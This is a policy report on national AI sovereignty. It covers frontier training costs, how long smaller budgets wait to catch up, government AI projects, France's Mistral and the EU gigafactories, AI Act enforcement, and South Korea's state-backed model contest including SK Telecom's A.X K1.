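The abilities also depend on one another. In a simple planning model by Singh and Sengupta, a country's control over its AI models rises with direct spending on them and with the product of its data capacity and computing capacity, each scored from 0 to 1. A country that scores 0.9 on computing and 0.1 on data gets a product of 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25, nearly three times as much from the same total. Singh and Sengupta assume this equation rather than estimate it from evidence, but it describes a real mistake, since a government can buy plenty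 of chips and then find that nobody has prepared the records it wanted to train on.

### What the frontier costs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020. An older Epoch estimate, for the period since 2016, is a factor of 2.4 a year. The cost of the most expensive known training run has recently grown more slowly than either estimate. The writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, roughly doubling each year. But Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, so the chart may be missing the most expensive ones.

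A country that budgeted only for the final training run would run out of money early. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, use only a minority of their research computing for final training runs, as OpenAI does. The rest goes to work such as running experiments and preparing artificial training data. Konwinski puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

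The leading companies' total spending is even larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Both totals include the cost of serving customers, much of which a country could avoid if it wanted a model only for its own use.

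Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of 100,000 chips the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. Relying partly on a consultancy's web page, they estimate that it costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The price looks too low. A hundred thousand chips would fill about 1,390 Nvidia racks, and at Bernstein's prices the computing hardware alone would cost about $4.7 billion. Buildings and power equipment would bring the total to about $8.2 billion.

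A second way of estimating the cost gives a similar figure. One of Nvidia's newer racks draws up to 142 kilowatts, according to the consultancy Analysys Mason (2026), so the cluster could need nearly 200 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt to build, which comes to about $7.5 billion for 200 megawatts. Even this cluster would be small by the leaders' standards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has some 550,000 chips.

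A country would also have to pay research staff, to whom Woodward and Rogoyski attribute between a quarter and a half of development costs, though the underlying estimate dates from 2024 and may no longer hold. A government would compete for them with Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn roughly $14 million and $6.5 million in revenue per employee, according to Epoch's figures from May. Few civil services could match what such companies can pay. Other countries may be losing fewer people, since the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

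Britain is a useful example because it has money, strong researchers and no frontier developer of its own (Google owns DeepMind, which started in London). Its government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. That means multiplying capacity by about 1.8 each year for five years, while the computing used to train frontier models has been growing fivefold a year. Isambard-AI, the country's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski say a single frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

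Britain has instead invested in most of the cheaper abilities. It can run models on Isambard-AI, its AI Security Institute tests foreign models, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government does not claim in official documents to be trying to match the frontier. These abilities did not prevent British users from being cut off in June.

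### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Suppose a country spends one twentieth of what the leading developer spends on training a model, and keeps its budget constant. (A twentieth of OpenAI's whole computing commitment for 2026 would be $2.5 billion, nearly as much as Britain's £2 billion.) It can't match today's best model now, but the cost of training a model of any given quality falls as methods improve. If that cost falls by a factor of r each year, the country can afford today's best model after L years, where

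r^L = 20, so L = ln 20 / ln r

If the cost falls threefold a year, the country trails by about 2.7 years (ln 20 / ln 3), and if it falls sixfold, by about 1.7 years.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance every eight months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the threefold case. Epoch finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has also risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Together, the two trends cut the cost by a factor of about 4.2 a year, which makes the wait 2.1 years. A sixfold annual fall would require algorithms to improve about fourfold a year.

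Meanwhile, the leaders spend more. If the cost of a frontier model rises 2.4 times over the next year and the country's budget stays flat, the new frontier model will cost 48 times that budget. The wait for that model will be ln 48 / ln 3, or 3.5 years. At Epoch's more recent cost growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the wait would be 3.9 years.

| | Cost of a given capability falls threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
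|---|---|---|
| Wait to match today's best model | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Wait to match the best model a year from now, flat budget | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Wait to match the best model three years from now, flat budget | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Wait if the country's budget also grows 2.4 times a year | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The last row shows that the country does much better if it keeps pace with the leaders' spending. But its budget would grow eightyfold in five years, so a programme that started at $2.5 billion a year would then cost about $200 billion a year.

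The calculation assumes that methods spread freely, so the country can use each improvement as soon as the leaders do. If the leaders kept every new method secret for a year, each wait with a flat budget would be a year longer. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps poorer developers as much as people often suppose. Even MiniMax and Z.ai need time and many experiments to find out which published ideas work. Rich developers can also copy poor ones, particularly when the poor ones publish their models, and researchers move in both directions.

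However, the calculation leaves out models that the country could download. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and several of them are open-weight. A government that only wants a good model soon would be foolish to train one from scratch with a twentieth of the leader's budget. A government might still train its own to build a skilled workforce, or because it fears that foreign developers will stop publishing weights.

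A lag of two or three years matters more for some jobs than for others. The labour ministry could probably summarise benefit claims with an older model. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model is also enough for much defensive security work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first. But they describe such a model as "a floor, not parity", because attackers may be using something newer.

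### What governments have bought so far

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the fullest public record of what countries are actually doing. To be included, a project must have documented government support with money or other resources behind it, an explicit national purpose, and real investment in AI infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to an infrastructure project or $250,000 to a model or data project. The index excludes the United States and China, ordinary purchases of commercial AI, and regulation that comes without investment in technology. It therefore provides little information about two of the five abilities, testing models and controlling them by law.

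CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by June 2026. Two-fifths of those countries have only one project each. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the new projects in the first half of 2026, and data only 5 per cent. Many governments may therefore be making the mistake that Singh and Sengupta's equation describes. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in infrastructure, models and data.

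Spending is much more concentrated than the number of projects. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside this group, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, which is enough for the cheaper abilities in Woodward and Rogoyski's table but far too little for a frontier cluster.

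These totals are poor evidence of what anyone has built, however. CNAS adds together announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because its sources often don't distinguish between them. Countries also use different accounting methods, and some publish no budgets. The entry for Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, for example, lists a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 Nvidia chips. At Bernstein's prices, 4,000 chips and their share of the building would cost about $330 million. The rest of the budget presumably pays for other things, but the index doesn't list them.

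More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the April and August editions. Over the same period, Nvidia's share of infrastructure projects fell from 52 to 45 per cent. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) uses the earlier figure.

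This could mean that countries are becoming less dependent or that they are disclosing less. For example, the entries for a planned Spanish health supercomputer and a new cluster in Cape Town don't name their chips. CNAS itself finds it hard to imagine any government computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

Governments also depend on foreign models. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama. Projects in five countries now use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. As of June, 21 projects were training models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS's August article puts their share at about 40 per cent of all model projects, but the index lists about 63, which would make it a third.

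About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. CNAS says the from-scratch models all lag far behind the frontier but can still be useful for particular jobs, as Switzerland's Apertus has been for translating confidential documents. Several of the governments behind these models worry about losing access to foreign ones. A working small model would let a ministry keep doing some of its tasks after a cut-off, and building it would leave the country with people who know how to train the next one.

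### Power at home

If a government runs its own AI, a foreign company can't easily switch it off, but citizens may have more to fear from their government. Hadshar's argument about an American chief executive who no longer needs other people's consent applies equally to a president with a loyal national AI system.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) use an old distinction from political science between Westphalian and domestic sovereignty. A state has Westphalian sovereignty if it keeps outsiders from exercising authority on its territory. Domestic sovereignty is about how the state organises authority internally and whether it has effective control. Mastering AI can give a country more Westphalian sovereignty while concentrating domestic power in very few hands. Yew and colleagues quote other researchers who warn that governments often use the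 language of digital sovereignty to disguise tighter control over their own people.

The government may favour a particular company. Joshi notes that the United Arab Emirates pursues national AI mainly through G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. Such a national champion can collect public money, scarce chips and government contracts until it is as hard to replace as the foreign supplier was.

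Foreign companies can also gain from a sovereignty programme, because they now sell "sovereign" data centres and models to governments. Yew and colleagues compare this with the concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since AI companies come to sell rather than to extract something. They suggest measuring how much technology the seller transfers. A government could ask, for instance, whether its own engineers could keep a data centre running if the seller's staff left.

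A government can abuse AI without having mastered it. Its police can spy on people with software rented from abroad, for example. But a supplier sometimes refuses, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and a state that owns its model doesn't need a supplier's permission.

A better reply is that the abilities don't all have to belong to the same people. A testing institute can report to parliament while the ministries run the models, courts can order either to hand over records, and the government can buy from more than one company. A country's courts also have much more power over a domestic company than over one in California. In a country with independent courts and a free press, mastery of AI organised this way could well leave citizens safer than dependence on a foreign supplier. Where the ruler already controls the courts, these safeguards wouldn't work in practice, and a national AI programme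 would probably make the ruler stronger.

### More builders

The other objection is that national AI programmes could make the world more dangerous. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes a diagram of how such programmes might turn into an arms race. A government compares its AI capability with a rival's, sees a gap and buys more chips, power and skilled labour. The rival sees the gap close and does the same. As those resources run short, each side can also gain by damaging the other's supply. Data centres are vulnerable because they are large and can't move, and Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

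Their model contains no data, and they assume from the start that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that states compete over it, so the model can't show that an arms race is likely. But they do point out that a single big national data centre gives a country's enemies a big target, a risk that sovereignty programmes seldom publicise.

More developers also means more places from which dangerous capabilities can leak. Each developer needs to protect its weights from thieves and its models from misuse, and a government institute building its first large model may be worse at this than Anthropic or Google. Konwinski argues instead that more good researchers should be able to work at the frontier, because safety comes from finding and correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation. This is a good argument about accidents and hidden flaws, but it is much weaker against deliberate misuse,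 because extra researchers can't recall a model that a criminal group has already copied.

Both worries are mainly about frontier training. A model fine-tuned for Swahili or a 30-billion-weight model trained from scratch adds little to what an attacker can do when Kimi K3 is free to download. Testing and legal control should, if anything, reduce the danger. Running models domestically is closer to what the worries are about, because the same chips can train models. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, including a single 72-chip rack.

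For a country that did reach the frontier, the remedies for the two objections would also conflict. Publishing the weights of a national model stops a ministry or a favoured company from monopolising it and lets outsiders examine it for hidden loyalties, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Publishing is an easy choice for a model years behind the frontier. If the model had the hacking skills of Mythos 5, the government would have to weigh the danger of strangers having it against the danger of being its sole holder.

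## France, Mistral and the European Union's computing programme

After the June cut-off, French politicians had two different hopes for their country's AI industry. Macron wants a fallback in case Washington stops sharing its best AI, and it would only have to be good enough to keep things running. Retailleau's comparison with nuclear power implies a higher standard, because France builds its own reactors and a similar AI industry would have to operate largely without foreign help.

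Both hopes rest mostly on Mistral, which three former researchers from Google's DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. It makes AI models and a chatbot, Le Chat, and increasingly builds data centres. Its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, said that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that Europe needs a provider of its own (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*).

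### Mistral's money and owners

Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists funding rounds of €105 million, €385 million, €600 million and €1.7 billion between June 2023 and September 2025. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, bringing its total equity funding to about €5.8 billion ($6.7 billion). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so Mistral's total would have covered about two months of Anthropic's computing at that rate.

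Bergqvist expects Mistral's annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by the end of the year. Axios reported about 70 times that for OpenAI. Investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times as much as Mistral in September.

Public money reaches Mistral mainly through shares. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors. The European Commission and companies such as Santander back the Scaleup Europe Fund, one of the three lead investors. The other two were Samsung and the American firm PSG Equity.

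The largest stake in Mistral on public record belongs to ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which paid €1.3 billion for 11 per cent in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Mistral's American investors include Nvidia, BlackRock and the venture capital firm a16z.

These foreign shareholders are probably less of a risk than they seem. The September investors together bought about 14 per cent of the company, and a minority shareholder can't switch off a model. The larger risk is that a foreign company eventually buys Mistral outright, although the French government can block takeovers in sensitive technologies.

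Less is public about Mistral's work for governments. *Mistral AI eyes €3B at €20B valuation*, an online repost that credits TechCrunch, lists partnerships with the French army and the government of Luxembourg but doesn't give their monetary value or terms, so it's hard to say how much of the French state could already fall back on Mistral.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered a preview of its biggest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, and the general release followed on 5 November.

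The model has 1.05 trillion weights, up from 675 billion in Large 3, which came out in December 2025. It is a "mixture of experts" with 128 specialised sub-networks, and it uses only four of them, plus a shared one, for each step of a calculation. About 52 billion weights are therefore active at a time. This makes the model much cheaper to run than its size suggests, although the hardware still has to hold all the weights in memory.

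Mistral (2026) charges $0.70 per million tokens of input and $2.10 per million tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A labour ministry would pay about 0.8 cents to have a 10,000-token case file summarised in 500 tokens. A million such files would cost roughly $8,000, so price is unlikely to stop anyone from using Mistral.

Mistral says Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. But Mistral's own documentation shows Chinese open-weight models ahead. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, so Large 4 is probably even further behind. Mistral also reports that, in its own tests, the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but fine-tuning can remove these refusals.

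Large 4's licence is more restrictive than Large 3's. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows nearly any use. Users can adapt Large 4 and run it commercially, but they need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. If Mistral went bankrupt or changed hands, a hospital with its own copy could keep running it. Another French cloud company could host Large 3 for hospitals without servers, but it could host Large 4 only if it already had a licence or the new owner granted one.

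### What Mistral still depends on

The most serious dependence is on Nvidia. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Its new data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, is designed for 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300s and 44 megawatts of power, according to IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026), and Mistral borrowed about $830 million for it. Nvidia chips already in France would survive a change of American export policy, but Mistral's plans for growth might not. (The chips also can't be made without ASML's machines, which gives Europe some leverage of its own.)

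The Paris site and another 23 megawatts in Sweden give Mistral 67 megawatts. It wants 200 by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. At the Paris site's ratio of chips to power, 200 megawatts would run about 63,000 chips, roughly a ninth as many as SpaceXAI has in Colossus 2. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 2030 target would cost more than five times all the equity Mistral has raised. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expects the capacity the company owns to roughly double over the next five years. That would leave Mistral far short of a gigawatt unless it rents most of the rest.

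In July, Microsoft agreed to pay several billion dollars to use Mistral's European computing capacity. The two companies had worked together since 2024, when Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral, but the new agreement involves no shares, and Microsoft did not take part in the September funding round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, says the deal revives old questions about sovereignty.

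Microsoft is the customer, so it can't cut Mistral off from computing power as a cloud provider could. But it could decline to renew the contract, which would leave Mistral with large debts and idle chips. Microsoft may also have a claim on capacity when French customers need it most. ChannelNews' *Microsoft prêt à engager plusieurs milliards de dollars* notes that the companies haven't disclosed the amount, the duration, or how much capacity Microsoft has reserved.

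Microsoft also sells Mistral's models through its Azure cloud and through Azure Local, which runs on the customer's premises. Microsoft (2026) says that Azure Local can work with no outside connection. That would keep a hospital's AI running if somebody cut the link to the cloud, though IO+ notes that the hospital's staff would then have to check updates and maintain the hardware themselves. ChannelNews adds that none of this guarantees protection from American laws that reach abroad. Using a French model therefore doesn't remove American jurisdiction if an American company delivers it.

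France is strongest in the energy layer, because its nuclear plants usually produce more electricity than the country needs. High European power prices matter less for AI than for steel. If power near Paris cost €50 more per megawatt-hour than in Texas, Mistral would pay an extra €19 million a year to run 44 megawatts continuously, which uses about 385,000 megawatt-hours. That is less than 3 per cent of what it borrowed to build the site. A shortage of grid connections would probably do more harm than high prices, because it could delay a data centre for years.

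### The gigafactories

Mistral can't pay for Europe's computing on its own. In February 2025 the European Commission launched a programme meant to help, InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion for investment in AI. Most of this is supposed to come from private investors, so reaching the target depends largely on them. The total included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI.

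On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them. The plan now combines up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments with at least €20 billion from private investors. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* give the terms:

| | Up to four smaller sites | Up to three larger sites |
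|---|---|---|
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Chips required in phase one, compared with Europe's most powerful AI factory today | At least as many | About twice as many |
| Chips required in phase two | Three times as many | At least four times as many |

If all seven sites went ahead, the EU would pay up to €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two. Participating governments would match this, bringing the total to up to €10 billion. The public money would buy computing time at the sites, and 18 member states, including France and Germany, have signed an agreement to purchase it jointly.

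The phase-one total is presumably why Stan (2026) writes, in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, that only about €1 billion is committed. According to ServerNews' *EuroHPC запускает тендер на строительство до семи ИИ-гигафабрик в Евросоюзе* (2026), most of the money is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

The tender was due to close on 12 November, with decisions expected by early 2027. Construction is to start that year, and each site is to open within 18 months of its contract being signed. The gigafactories were therefore still proposals in December 2026, and the first may not open until the second half of 2028.

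Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend the equivalent of the gigafactory programme's €30 billion (about $35 billion) every two and a half weeks in 2026. InvestAI's full €200 billion, spread over several years, is only slightly more than Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026.

The comparison in chips is just as lopsided. If the tender's benchmark is Jupiter, a German supercomputer with roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, seven completed gigafactories would need at least 580,000 chips in total, about as many as SpaceXAI has in Colossus 2. At the $8.2 billion per 100,000 chips that Bernstein's prices imply, they would cost some $47 billion, a third more than the programme expects to raise. Chips may get cheaper by 2028, but if they don't, investors will have to contribute more than the minimum or the EU will get fewer sites.

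Europe can benefit without matching American spending, since American companies are building for customers all over the world. Seven gigafactories would be plenty for running public services, and would let European researchers train models that they currently can't. They would do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American chips, so the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning consortia get hardware. The letters may help if the problem is a long queue of customers, but they don't bind the US Commerce Department, which decides on export licences.

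### Rules as a lever

The EU can also influence AI companies by regulating them, without building anything itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

All providers of such models must document how the models work, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says the Office can demand technical documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to fix problems. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Office can interview a company's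 staff and cut off the company's access to the EU market.

A fine of three per cent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' sales. A fast-growing AI company could afford that once, so losing the European market is probably the stronger threat.

So far the Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August (lawyers disagree on whether it was the 24th or the 29th). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

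In November the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. An open letter that month urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, and AP reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people. The open letter objects that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

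This supports a common objection to the European approach, that rules without technical capability manage dependence but don't reduce it. A regulator that can't test a frontier model has to trust much of what the developer tells it. But testing is one of the cheaper capabilities, and the EU could buy much more of it for the price of a single gigafactory. Managing dependence still has some value. Italy got OpenAI to change its privacy practices without having a rival to ChatGPT, and the AI Office has stronger powers and represents a market of 27 countries.

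The objection is much harder to answer when it comes to access. The AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the European market, but France's problem in June was getting one. If the Commission had fined Anthropic for withdrawing Fable 5, it would have punished a company for obeying its own government, and removing Anthropic's remaining models would have made the cut-off worse.

Washington can also retaliate. Soares (2026) recalls in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". He didn't threaten to withhold AI, but after June, a European official deciding whether to fine an American developer has to consider that he might.

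### A French hospital in an access cut

In June, a French hospital would hardly have needed Mistral, because Anthropic's older models still worked. But if a future American order barred every American developer from serving France, the effect on a hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters would depend on how it gets its model. The table covers this order and two others that Washington could give.

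| The hospital uses | Order to US model developers | Order to US cloud companies | No licences for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American model in an American cloud | Stops | Stops | Keeps working, but capacity may run short |
| A Mistral model in Microsoft's cloud | Keeps working | Stops | Keeps working, but capacity may run short |
| A Mistral model in Mistral's data centre | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working, but capacity may run short |
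| A Mistral model on its own servers | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working until the hardware wears out |

A large hospital or a group of smaller ones could afford the last row. Mistral's examples for Large 4 use eight chips, compared with the 64 that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. At Bernstein's prices, eight chips with their share of the building and power equipment would cost roughly $650,000. The hospitals would also need staff to maintain the system and would have to test it on their own letters before an emergency.

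Hospitals that had not prepared would all turn to Mistral in the same week. Even if each of the 13,800 chips planned near Paris did the work of three H100s, together they would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing power that five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. Mistral needs some of the chips for training, and Microsoft has reserved an unknown share of Mistral's capacity. Somebody would have to decide whether hospitals got access before banks, and there is no public sign that the French government has settled this with Mistral.

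Mistral would help much less with the most advanced uses. It gives a specialised version of Large 4 to selected security firms such as Orange Cyberdefense, but has published no evidence that this version matches Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. A French cybersecurity agency that lost access to Mythos 5 would be safer with Large 4 than with nothing, but still worse off than its American counterpart.

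A hospital with its own servers could get much the same protection from a Chinese open-weight model, which might also write better letters. Mistral's own data centres can run some Chinese models. Mensch still argues for training French models, on the grounds that nobody outside China knows how long Chinese companies will keep releasing upgrades or whether Beijing will restrict their export. He wants to assure customers that they will keep getting better models. That is a good reason for France to support Mistral, but for now Mistral can fulfil that promise only if the United States keeps letting Nvidia sell it chips.

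## State-backed model building in South Korea and Japan

France is relying mostly on one company for domestic AI, whereas South Korea has made its companies compete for public support. In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, a contest in which teams build large general-purpose models and the ministry eliminates some teams after each round. Japan's government is backing a single consortium, Noetra, which will build AI mainly for robots and factories.

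### South Korea's contest

The ministry started with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. They aimed to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The state mainly supplies chips. For the second half of 2026 it promised each remaining team about 1,000 Nvidia B200s, which would cost some 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

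Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026, and another start-up, Motif Technologies, joined through an extra selection. In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, although its model had outscored the other three on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said that no model from outside the United States and China had scored higher than Motif's.

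Motif lost because standard tests counted for only 40 of the 100 points, while experts awarded 35 and users 25. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the best and worst teams were 4 points apart on the tests and 5 points apart on user scores, and that officials thought Motif's model was less usable than the others. Motif objected, but the other three teams went on to the final round.

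The decision makes sense if the project aims to get Korean AI into offices and factories, but much less sense if it aims to get as close to the frontier as possible. A country that fears being cut off from foreign AI has reasons to want both. Even a very capable model is little use in an emergency if nobody has connected it to essential software, such as the system that pays benefits.

### How SK Telecom built A.X K1

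SK Telecom developed its first entry, A.X K1, in about four months. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, like Mistral Large 4. A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active at a time.

At one byte per weight, A.X K1 takes up 519 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip holds about 140 gigabytes, so one server with eight of them could hold the model with room to spare. SK Telecom published the weights, so a labour ministry could run the model on its own server. LLM Reference's *A.X K1* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, the same as Mistral Large 3's.

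As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active weight for every token of text: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A.X K1 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the total comes to

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ calculations.

SK Telecom had budgeted for slightly more, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 1,024 H200s running for 75 days. That is more than half of what DeepSeek used for R1 and more than twice the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

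SK Telecom had expected each chip to perform 384 trillion calculations a second, but its initial set-up reached only 95 trillion because the chips spent too much time exchanging data over the network. Dividing the model among the chips differently raised this to 261 trillion, and other changes brought it to 302 trillion. To make up the shortfall, the company expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips several days into a run of about 73 days.

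This shows what a country gains by training a model when it could have downloaded one. Korean engineers now know how to fix a problem that people who only fine-tune models rarely meet on this scale. But they have not worked anywhere near frontier scale. Woodward and Rogoyski's standard frontier cluster of 100,000 chips is 65 times as large as SK Telecom's, and Kimi K3 has more than five times as many weights as A.X K1.

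SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models, and some of the results were good:

| Test | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics in English (AIME25) | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| The same mathematics in Korean | 86.9 | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| General knowledge in Korean (KMMLU) | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| Advanced Korean language (KoBALT) | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
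| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 36.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 |

The company claims a distinctive advantage in Korean, which these results support mainly for mathematics. A.X K1 came first outright on only one of the five tests of Korean knowledge and language. Its weakness on long documents would also matter to a ministry that wanted summaries of case files.

SK Telecom's *A.X K2* lists its successor, A.X K2, with 688 billion weights, of which 33 billion are again active. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reports that the model's score from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, fell from 35 in August to 9 by 2 December, when the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 66. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so the drop doesn't mean that the model got worse.

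The ministry's 95 per cent target means little unless it is tied to a particular test. A.X K2 reached 14 per cent of the leading model's score on December's index, but it could reach 95 per cent without being any more capable if the test were easy enough for both models to get nearly full marks.

Researchers at Seoul National University tested how well domestic and foreign models handle Korean, using 9,396 questions. 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, reports that the best foreign model beat the best Korean one in all seven areas, by 4 to 24 percentage points. The study used older and mostly smaller Korean models, not the contest entries, so its results don't measure how good those entries are. But the results weaken the argument that South Korea needs its own model because foreign developers neglect its language.

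### The dispute over training from scratch

SK Telecom says it trained A.X K1 from scratch, as the contest required. In January 2026 a dispute broke out over what "from scratch" meant and whether all the teams had done it.

The head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived its entry from a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. He had compared a small group of weights in the two models and found them very similar. However, those weights usually start at 1 and often stay close to it, so they can look similar even in unrelated models. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts, and he apologised.

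Naver Cloud's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in the component that converted images into numbers. Naver acknowledged this but said that the component was a standard part it could replace, and that the language model was its own. The ministry decided that the entry wasn't independent enough and eliminated it. NC AI was eliminated because of its scores.

The ministry required teams, at a minimum, to start with fresh weights and train them themselves. SK Telecom says A.X K1 met this condition, but the company still drew heavily on foreign work. It used design features that DeepSeek had published, trained the model on American chips, and used open-source models to generate some of the training data.

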